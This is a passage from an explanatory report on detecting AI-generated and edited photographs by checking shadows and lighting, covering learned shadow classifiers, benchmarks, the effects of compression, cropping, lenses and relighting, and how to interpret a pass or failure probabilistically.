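A detector with an AUC of 0.80 can also miss most fakes when false alarms are kept rare. If the scores of real and generated pictures follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 13% of fakes at a false alarm rate of 1%. In the newsroom example, it would find 6 of the 50 fakes and wrongly flag about ten genuine photographs. If the fakes were like the SDXL street scenes, where its AUC was 0.57, it would find one at the same false alarm rate.

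### What the network may have learned

A classifier's success in separating two groups of pictures doesn't show that either group breaks the laws of optics, because any consistent difference between the groups could be enough. For example, a generator might tend to put one large sofa in the middle of the room with a broad shadow beneath it, while people might photograph rooms from the doorway with furniture cut off at the edges. A network could then separate the masks by their size and position even if every generated shadow were correct.

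The two sets differed in simple ways. In the draft, a basic statistical model that saw only the distribution of colours could correctly sort roughly 90% of the pictures. One of the outdoor collections, Berkeley DeepDrive, consists of views from cars, but a caption such as "a street with parked cars" doesn't specify that viewpoint, so the generated pictures may not share it.

Sarkar and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested whether simple statistics, such as the number of object-shadow pairs, could identify generated images on their own. These statistics reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.68, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for the shadow classifier, so the classifier uses more than a count. But a count is a crude measure of layout, and it gets about halfway from chance to the classifier's score without any information about where the light is. The comparison doesn't cover the sizes, shapes and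 positions of the masks.

The network may also learn to recognize errors made by the program that draws the masks, if that program misses more shadows in generated pictures or cuts them off in a way typical of such pictures. The same errors would spoil an actual shadow-line test, where small mistakes at the shadow's edge become large ones.

Testing on recent photographs checked only whether the network had learned the quirks of a few old photo collections. The network did better than guessing on the recent photographs, sometimes by a comfortable margin. It could still be relying on differences between how people frame photographs and how generators compose pictures, since those would persist in new photographs too.

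Results on unseen generators are the best evidence for the physical interpretation, since a layout pattern peculiar to Kandinsky wouldn't help a classifier detect pictures from PixArt-α. But generators trained on similar collections of pictures may share patterns of composition as well as errors of geometry. The results on DeepFloyd are also hard to reconcile with the physical interpretation. The draft suggests that DeepFloyd's pictures have smaller geometric errors, which would explain the low scores. Yet the final paper reports that a classifier trained on DeepFloyd pictures detects them reliably and does poorly on other generators. DeepFloyd's geometry evidently does differ from that of real photographs, but not in the same way as other generators' geometry. A network that had learned the general rule for shadows shouldn't need retraining for each generator.

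The outdoor results suggest the same thing. The Kandinsky-trained classifier did worse outdoors with all three unseen generators, even though sunlit streets should be the easiest place for a shadow check because they have only one light. This isn't decisive, since the classifier had a third as many outdoor pictures to learn from and many of the street photographs probably have cloudy skies.

### What the saliency maps add

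The researchers also used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of the input that most affected a network's score. In one generated room, it highlights two chairs whose shadows imply different lights. In a Firefly street scene, the shadows of two buses point in opposite directions. Some of the highlighted errors are less clear, such as a shadow problem beside a chair that the supplement describes as "difficult to check but plausible".

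These examples show that the classifier sometimes responds to regions with real errors. But the masks contain only objects and shadows, so a highlight will often fall on a shadow whatever the reason for the score. A long shadow might raise the score because its length is unusual for a picture of a living room, rather than because it points the wrong way. The paper doesn't report how often highlighted shadows fail a shadow-line test, or how often the maps highlight shadows in genuine photographs that look equally "wrong".

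They also present the shadow classifier as complementary to the other two. On 19,588 hard SDXL pictures of indoor scenes, it flagged 65%, while the line and perspective classifiers flagged 87% each. It caught 285 pictures (1.5%) that the other two missed. The three don't seem independent, though. The shadow classifier flagged 68% of the pictures that both others flagged and only 40% of those that both missed. Perhaps badly made pictures tend to have several kinds of error, or perhaps all three networks respond to the same unusual layouts.

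A fairly simple experiment could test whether the network relies on shadow direction or on layout. Researchers could take the masks from genuine photographs and redraw one object's shadow as if the sun were elsewhere, changing nothing else. If the score rose, the network would be using the direction of the shadow. They could also test it on computer-rendered scenes that have a generator's typical layouts but perfect shadows. If the network flagged these scenes, it would be relying on layout, since a physical check would pass them.

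### A benchmark with known errors

*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* applies similar reasoning to vision-language models. The researchers rendered 500 scenes, each in one correct version and ten versions with a known error, such as a missing shadow, a shadow in the wrong direction or a false reflection. They trained three models on some of the scenes and tested them on others.

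A program can produce the same shadow error either by changing the light in the scene or by copying in a shadow from a second rendering. The models were trained on errors made with one method, and the final test used errors made with the other. If a model had learned the physical rule, the change of method shouldn't matter much.

One model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 64.0 at naming the type of error in new scenes, but 52.4 when the objects, materials and lighting were unfamiliar and 40.8 when the method was unfamiliar. These scores are macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false ones and gives each type equal weight. For the easier task of telling whether anything was wrong, the corresponding score fell from 94.8 to 77.9.

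Some of what the model learned carried over, because always giving the most common answer would score only 1.5 on naming the error. But much of its original success came from traces of how the researchers made the errors. It also had an advantage over Sarkar and colleagues' shadow network because its training labels marked which pictures contained a wrong shadow.

### Later detectors that mention light

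Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 use lighting or shadows. The *ClueAegis* benchmark includes pictures from Sarkar and colleagues' collection and new ones generated by FLUX, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Z-Image. It has about 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures for each of 12 forensic skills. For the "shadow consistency" skill, a vision-language model chose the generated pictures by judging whether their shadows revealed that they were generated.

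ClueAegis scored 99.7% on the shadow pictures, but CNNSpot, an older pixel classifier with no separate step for shadows, scored 93%, presumably after training on similar pictures. A high score in the "shadow" column is therefore not evidence that a detector examined the shadows. The choice of pictures is also doubtful, because vision-language models judged shadow direction badly in ShadowBench.

Written explanations can be misleading in the same way. *AIGI-Holmes* (2025) presents a detector that explains its verdicts in words. The paper gathered explanations with prompts that told a model the picture was AI-generated and, in one case, that it contained "some errors in projective geometry". That prompt suggested inconsistent shadows and lines that fail to converge as possible clues. A model that already has the answer can describe bad shadows fluently without measuring any. In the ClueAegis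 comparison, AIGI-Holmes scored 51% on the shadow pictures, about the same as guessing.

Other work uses geometry more directly. *Physics-Grounded Attached Shadow Detection* (2025) estimates the light direction from shadows and surface normals, uses that estimate to find more shadows, and repeats. This is much closer to a lighting check than a network trained on masks, but it is meant to find shadows, not fakes. *Geometric Inconsistency Localization in Multi-View Image Sets* (2026) looks for parts of a scene that don't agree across several pictures, so it can't help an editor who has only one.

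A search found no published test of Sarkar and colleagues' method on generators from 2025 or 2026, so it seems to be unknown whether the shadow classifier still works. The only re-implementation found was a student project by AlRabah, Rao and colleagues, *Fake Image Detection via Visual and Frequency Cues*, which used the same four generators as the original. The students report over 97% accuracy on "easy" pictures, but they also used frequency measurements, so this figure doesn't measure how well the geometry works alone.

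### Automating the wedge test

The masks contain enough information to check whether the shadows are physically consistent. A program could draw a wedge from each shadow around the whole silhouette of its object, then use linear programming to look for a single light position that fits every wedge. The search for recent detectors found none that both does this and reports its false alarms.

Reliability is probably the main obstacle. Suppose the software pairs a shadow with the wrong object, or draws its outline badly, so that 2% of wedges exclude the real light. In a picture with ten shadows, the chance of at least one bad wedge is

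$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\% .$$

The false alarm rate could easily be far above 1%, even though not every bad wedge would cause a conflict. A human examiner can leave out a doubtful shadow, but a program would need a good measure of its own uncertainty to do the same. Wider wedges would make the program miss more fakes.

### A score compared with a proof

When hand-drawn wedges don't overlap, an examiner can point to the three shadows and say that no single light could have cast them all. James O'Brien, who helped develop the wedge test, told Than that in such a case "the image is a phony". An opposing expert can reply that one wedge is wrong or that there was a second lamp, and a court can look at the picture and decide.

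An examiner can conclude from a learned detector's score only that the picture resembles generated pictures more than real ones. A saliency map shows where the network responded, but not which physical rule the picture broke. But researchers can measure a learned detector's false alarm rate on thousands of genuine photographs, which nobody has done for hand-drawn shadow lines. That rate is valid only for photographs like the ones in the test, and a test set of rooms from one collection and streets from another doesn't represent all the photographs a newsroom receives.

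New generators affect the two methods differently. According to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a generator's statistical fingerprint depends on its weights and sampling procedure, so it shifts with every release. In Sarkar and colleagues' supplement, a pixel network trained on PixArt-α street scenes had an AUC of 0.83 on that generator but 0.23 on SDXL, so it usually rated an SDXL picture as more genuine than a real photograph. The shadow classifier never failed that badly in the reported tests, but it performed close to chance on DeepFloyd.

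One way to avoid dependence on particular generators is to train a detector on real photographs alone. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that learns regularities in real photographs and flags pictures that depart from them. It sets its threshold using a separate group of real photographs and keeps that threshold for every generator. Physical checks also avoid dependence on particular generators, but a picture that this detector flags as unusual may still be physically possible.

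Better generators don't make the shadow-line rule less valid or raise its false alarm rate, which depends on genuine photographs and on the examiner. They can, however, reduce the number of fakes it catches. FLUX.1 Kontext already puts most missing shadows on roughly the right side, and *ControlVP* (2025) offers a tool that lets users correct the vanishing points of generated pictures. Sarkar and colleagues speculated that correcting the geometry would take structural changes to generators rather than more training data. If a later generator fixes the geometry, a physical check will pass more fakes. A learned detector might keep catching them by their layout, and its users could mistakenly believe that it was finding bad shadows.

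## Compressed, edited and unusual photographs

People have often forwarded, screenshotted, cropped or filtered a photograph before an examiner sees it. Each of these operations interferes with a different step of a lighting check, but some steps still work after all of them.

### Compression and screenshots

JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, saves space by dividing a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discarding fine detail in each. This doesn't move objects or shadows, so the line from the tip of a shadow through the top of the lamppost that casts it still leads to the sun. But heavy compression turns a sharp shadow tip into a smudge a few pixels wide, making it harder to click in the right place. JPEG keeps the average brightness of each block, so a gradual change in brightness across a coat also survives, though it may break up into visible steps.

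A screenshot usually resizes the picture, and the app that sends it on may compress it again. Photographing a flat screen from an angle changes the picture's proportions, but straight lines stay straight, and lines that met at one point still do. The shadow-line test therefore still works on such a copy, provided the lens used to photograph the screen doesn't bend the lines. An estimate of the sun's elevation will be wrong unless the examiner first corrects the perspective.

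Matern and colleagues measured how much compression and resizing affect shading methods. They collected 450 pictures of two people, including 150 in which they had pasted one person in from another photograph. They ran four lighting methods and two statistical detectors on the pictures, then repeated the test on smaller, more compressed copies. The table gives the AUCs for two of the lighting methods and both statistical detectors.

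| Method | 1,280 pixels | 960 pixels, JPEG quality 70 | 600 pixels, JPEG quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, whole object | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Lighting, outline only | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Noise statistics (2015) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Neural network (2018) | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The statistical detectors' performance fell almost to chance, while the lighting methods' performance barely changed. The whole-object method had an advantage because it always converts a picture to 640 pixels on its longer side before analysing it, so resizing to 960 pixels made little difference. The compression did test it, however. An AUC of 0.77 is modest.

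No such figures seem to exist for hand-drawn shadow lines. The simulations by Kee and colleagues didn't cover compression or downsizing.

Newer learned detectors have the same weakness as the older statistical ones. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that one resize and JPEG re-save, or a mild blur, lowers the scores of trained detectors by 19 to 27 points. In *DailyBench* (2026), detectors generally became less accurate as JPEG quality dropped from 90 to 50. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a harsher test set made by sending 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through apps such as WhatsApp, X and Instagram two to six times. The researchers also rephotographed images from screens and made copies from prints. According to *Simplicity Prevails* (2026), two specialised detectors caught fewer than 1% of the fakes in this test set, while a simple classifier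 built on MetaCLIP 2, a general-purpose image-recognition network, was correct about 72% of the time.

Developers can make a detector more robust by training it on compressed and blurred pictures. But *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) points out that such training can't cover every route an image might take through a social network.

Some benchmarks hide how much compression harms detection. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve slightly after heavy compression, partly because the benchmark's real photographs were already JPEGs. When the researchers saved every picture in the same way before testing, half of the improvement disappeared, and nearly all of the rest came from pictures made by one old generator. Tests of lighting checks on compressed pictures need the same precaution.

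Strong compression destroys most of the fine traces in a photograph, but forensic researchers can avoid this problem by using evidence that covers a larger area. Hadwiger and Riess (2022), in *Deep Metric Color Embeddings for Splicing Localization in Severely Degraded Images*, therefore look for composites by modelling how a camera and its surroundings colour a scene. Shading also survives compression, largely because it too covers a larger area.

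### Resizing

Shrinking a photograph reduces the accuracy of shadow lines more than compressing it does. An examiner's clicks are off by about the same number of pixels in a small picture as in a large one, but each pixel in the small picture covers more of the scene, so the same error spans a greater distance there.

In the earlier three-object example, the forger moved a shadow by 20 pixels, which made its line miss the light by 100 pixels. If someone shrinks the picture to a fifth of its width, a 2-pixel error in clicking on the shadow in the small copy equals 10 pixels in the original. That error moves the line by 50 original pixels at the light, half as far as the forger's change did.

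That would be tolerable for a single click, but the test needs six. Suppose each click has a random sideways error of about 2 pixels. In a genuine picture at full size, the third line would typically pass about 32 pixels from the point where the other two cross, so a miss of 100 pixels would stand out. In the small copy, the typical miss would be roughly 160 original pixels, so the examiner couldn't tell whether a 100-pixel miss came from forgery or from inaccurate clicks.

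Using wedges prevents the false alarm, but an examiner would still miss the fake. Allowing for 2-pixel errors at both ends of the forged shadow's line in the small copy means accepting any light between $x = 290$ and $x = 510$, a range that includes the true light at $x = 500$.

The eye-highlight method loses even more accuracy. An iris 30 pixels wide in the original is 6 pixels wide in the small copy, where misplacing the highlight by one pixel changes the estimated light direction by almost 30 degrees.

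Enlarging a small copy of a photograph doesn't restore the lost detail. An AI upscaler may produce a sharp corner, but the corner's position is partly a guess. The examiner should therefore look for a larger copy before drawing any lines.

### Cropping

Cropping may remove some shadow lines, but it doesn't change the rest. In Kee and colleagues' simulations, a random light position satisfied eight constraints about 5% of the time and three about 25% of the time. A crop that removes five of eight shadows therefore makes a false shadow much more likely to pass.

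A forger could remove most of the evidence by cropping one of Farid's pictures of three cubes to a single cube.

Cropping also moves the centre of the picture, which matters when an examiner calculates the sun's elevation. In the three-object example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the elevation was 52 degrees. Suppose the original was 1,000 pixels high, with the horizon across the middle, and someone removes the top 300 pixels. The horizon is now 150 pixels above the centre, so an examiner who doesn't know about the crop will think the camera was tilted down by 8.5 degrees. The calculation then gives

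$$\arctan\frac{1450}{1000} - \arctan\frac{150}{1000} \approx 47^\circ .$$

The error of more than 5 degrees would be enough for Li, Qu and colleagues' system to reject a true caption, even though the shadow lines haven't moved.

### Filters and tone mapping

Filters change the brightness that shading methods rely on, but not all of them change the estimated light direction by much.

The table shows how three kinds of editing would change the brightness of the grey ball from the section on shading. It gives the brightness at three points on the ball's outline and the estimate based on those three values.

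| Edit | Right | Midway | Top | Estimated light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 149 | 130 | 53° |
| Brighten the whole picture with one smooth curve | 167 | 195 | 182 | 54° |
| Brighten only the right side | 130 | 149 | 130 | 45° |
| Cut off everything above 135 | 110 | 135 | 130 | 60° |

The smooth curve does little harm here because it applies equally to every part of the ball. The second edit resembles local tone mapping, in which a phone brightens dark areas and darkens bright ones so that both show detail. The phone may adjust two people differently, for example if one stands in front of a window. Their shading would then suggest different lights even though the same lamp lit both. The third edit is clipping, which happens when a bright area exceeds the largest value the file can store.

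None of these edits moves a cast shadow, but strong contrast can make a soft edge look sharper than it was. The examiner may then trust the edge's position too much.

Filters can also remove evidence that other forensic tests need. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (Schetinger, Iuliani and colleagues, 2016) explains that simple smoothing can erase traces of compression and of the camera's sensor, though it also softens edges in a detectable way. Smoothing that preserves edges can be almost invisible. A smoothed picture may still have usable shadows.

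### Lenses and panoramas

The shadow-line test assumes that the camera recorded straight lines as straight. Very wide lenses often bend them, pulling points near the edge of the frame towards the centre. The next table shows where the three lines in the example would cross the height of the light in a genuine picture with lens distortion. The percentage is how far the lens pulls in a point 500 pixels from the centre. Points nearer the centre move much less.

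| Distortion | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 3% | 496 | 502 | 520 |
| 15% | 478 | 508 | 618 |

At 3%, the third line is about 20 pixels out, which is no worse than ordinary clicking errors. At 15%, it misses the other two by more than 100 pixels, as much as the forged shadow did, so an examiner who ignored the lens would wrongly flag the photograph.

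Farid advises reversing lens distortion before drawing any lines. If that isn't possible, Kee and colleagues suggest widening the wedges to allow for the largest shift the lens could have caused. A curved door frame or horizon is a warning sign of distortion. Cropping makes the correction harder, because the distortion is no longer centred in the picture.

A wide lens also stretches objects near the edge of the frame, even when it keeps lines straight. This doesn't affect the shadow-line test, but it can cause errors in a shading method that relies on a head or ball appearing round. Giroux and colleagues had to reshape stretched spheres before measuring the light on them.

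Panoramas are even harder to check. A phone makes one by joining many pictures taken while the camera turns, and it usually maps them onto a curved surface. Straight lines in the scene can become curves, so drawing straight lines across the finished panorama isn't a reliable way to check its shadows. People may also have moved between shots. An examiner could convert a narrow section back to an ordinary view and test that, but shouldn't compare shadows at opposite ends of an unconverted panorama.

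### Slopes, lamps and soft shadows

Sloping ground can't make the shadow-line test fail, but it can make the horizon check and any calculation from a shadow's length unreliable. If the camera is level and the slope is even, lines from shadow tips through the bases of upright posts still meet on the vertical line through the sun's projection point, but not on the horizon. If one post stands on a slope and another on level ground, their lines will cross the horizon in different places, and a careless examiner might mistake the picture for a fake.

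A nearby lamp causes the opposite problem. The shadow lines still meet at the lamp, but the shading differs from person to person because the lamp is in a different direction from each of them. If a lamp hangs a metre above the midpoint between two heads that are a metre apart, its light reaches one face from about 27 degrees to the right of vertical and the other from about 27 degrees to the left. Even with perfect measurements, the two light directions would therefore differ by 53 degrees in a genuine photograph.

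Matern and colleagues found cases like this in a standard forensic collection of 200 pictures, half of which had people pasted in. In some genuine photographs, a different lamp lit each face, or one face cast a shadow on another. Many of the composites combined people photographed with a frontal flash, so the light on them matched. Both problems lowered the scores of the lighting methods they tried, which all had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.56 even before compression. The two statistical detectors scored 0.72 and 0.80 on the same pictures but dropped to 0.50 and 0.53 after resizing and compression, so neither approach was much use on those copies.

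Several lamps can also defeat the shadow-line test, as explained earlier, especially if each one lights a separate part of the room.

Soft shadows cause errors because they have no exact edge. The sun looks about half a degree wide, so even a sunlit shadow is slightly blurred. At noon in London on 21 December, the top edge of a standing person's shadow fades out over about 25 centimetres of ground. A window is a much broader source. If it is a metre wide and 3 metres from a vase, the shadow of the vase's rim blurs by about 10 centimetres for every 30 centimetres the light travels past the rim.

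Two examiners could reasonably choose different points within that blur. Kee and colleagues expect their method to extend to broad lights that cast fairly well-defined shadows, but the examiner would need wide wedges. Drawing a thin line from a soft or rounded shadow can cause a false alarm, as happened with the shadow under Oswald's nose.

### Relit portraits

Some phones let the user add artificial light to a face after taking the picture. If the sun is on the left and casts a person's shadow on a wall to the right, but the user brightens the right side of the face, the shading on the face no longer matches the shadow.

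The check has correctly detected a conflict in the lighting, because software changed the light on the face. But this doesn't show whether the person was standing by that wall, which is what readers care about. A newsroom that published "the lighting is impossible, so the picture is fake" would be wrong on that point. The cast shadows would still be consistent with one another, which should prompt the examiner to ask about retouching.

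Giroux and colleagues cite recent generative models that relight whole photographs and videos and let users specify the lighting. If photographers adopt such tools for ordinary retouching, inconsistent shading will become weaker evidence of deception. Tools that also repaint cast shadows could introduce errors into an otherwise authentic picture.

### Pictures with nothing to measure

The check will miss many fakes because the images contain too little usable evidence. An overcast scene has no crisp shadows, and a close portrait may have no second object to compare. A crowd can have many shadows but few that an examiner can confidently match to a particular person.

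Matern and colleagues ran an automatic version of their method on 1,050 genuine and 450 manipulated pictures from a forensic competition. Only 35% contained two objects that the program could compare. A human examiner could probably use more of the pictures, by choosing objects that the program didn't recognise or by drawing shadow lines. But the program also analysed objects that an examiner might reject.

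The sharp corners and tips that Farid recommends using aren't common in news photographs. Someone who wanted a fake to pass a shadow check could also ask the image generator for a cloudy scene.

An examiner should report that such a picture couldn't be tested, not that it passed. Schetinger and colleagues make a similar point with a scale for forensic findings. Its lowest level, zero, means that the analyst found no evidence of alteration, and they deliberately group genuine pictures and undetected fakes together at that level.

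### Small AI edits

When a forger uses AI to change a small part of a real photograph, most of the shadows remain genuine. Replacing a face leaves the body's shadow on the ground unchanged, and that shadow still fits if the new head is about the same size as the old one. Changing a badge or a uniform's colour may not alter any shadows. An examiner can therefore draw many accurate lines from shadows to the objects that cast them, find that they all meet at the sun, and still not detect the edit.

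As with other inpainting, the shading on the replaced area is often roughly right. Schetinger and colleagues warned in 2016 that even the blending tools of the time could produce plausible lighting when swapping a face on an existing head. Matern and colleagues say their method isn't suited to inpainting because it needs two prominent objects to compare.

Removing something from a photograph can leave better evidence, because a forger who erases a person may forget to erase the shadow. If the forger erases both, that leaves a patch of repainted ground, which a lighting check can't test.

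Checking light and shadow is most likely to reveal an edit when it adds something large in strong sunlight, such as an extra person on a pavement. The new person needs a shadow, and the genuine shadows nearby show where the sun was. The examiner still has to compare the addition with an original part of the photograph, not with another addition.

### Shadows added by software

Forgers used to have to paint an added object's shadow by hand, and many got it wrong. Researchers in image composition, who want inserted furniture or film props to look natural, have been automating the job for years. Schetinger and colleagues warned that a forger could use such tools to paste in an object, relight it and give it a convincing shadow. They also noted that if a tool doesn't account for all of the scene's lighting, its shadows may look right but still fail a geometric test.

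*VSDiffusion* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for adding shadows. The system first predicts roughly where the shadow should fall, and then a diffusion model draws it, guided by estimates of the scene's depth and lighting. The lighting estimate uses the same kind of spherical-harmonic coefficients that forensic examiners use to describe lighting.

Li and Zhang call the problem "ill-posed", meaning that one photograph is compatible with many different shadows, because it doesn't show how far away the ground is, the shape of the back of the object or exactly where the light was. They say earlier learned systems often fail to produce plausible shadows in complex scenes. Their own system narrows the range of possible shadows and set new best results on most measures in a widely used dataset. It still has to estimate depth and light from one picture, so small errors in direction seem likely.

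An edited object can now have a shadow that looks right to most people. An examiner can no longer expect the shadow to be missing or on the wrong side, and has to look for errors of a few degrees. These small errors are the hardest to measure in photographs that are compressed, resized or softly lit.

### What a pass or failure does to the odds

The value of a result depends on how often genuine pictures fail as well as on how often fakes do. Nobody has measured either rate for shadow checks on current generators, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose half of generated pictures with usable shadows fail the check, along with 5% of genuine ones, and that 10% of the pictures an examiner receives are generated. Then

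$$P(\text{generated} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 53\%,$$

$$P(\text{generated} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 5.5\%.$$

Out of 1,000 such pictures, 50 generated and 45 genuine ones would fail. A failure would raise the probability that a picture is generated from 10% to slightly over 50%, which justifies more investigation but not an accusation. A pass would roughly halve the original 10%. The probability would stay at 10% for a picture with no usable shadows, assuming that generated and genuine pictures are equally likely to lack them.

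Poor copies would make both a pass and a failure less informative. Suppose that, on small and blurry versions of the same pictures, the check caught only 20% of the generated ones and wrongly failed 10% of the genuine ones. A picture that failed would then have an 18% chance of being generated, and one that passed would have a 9% chance.
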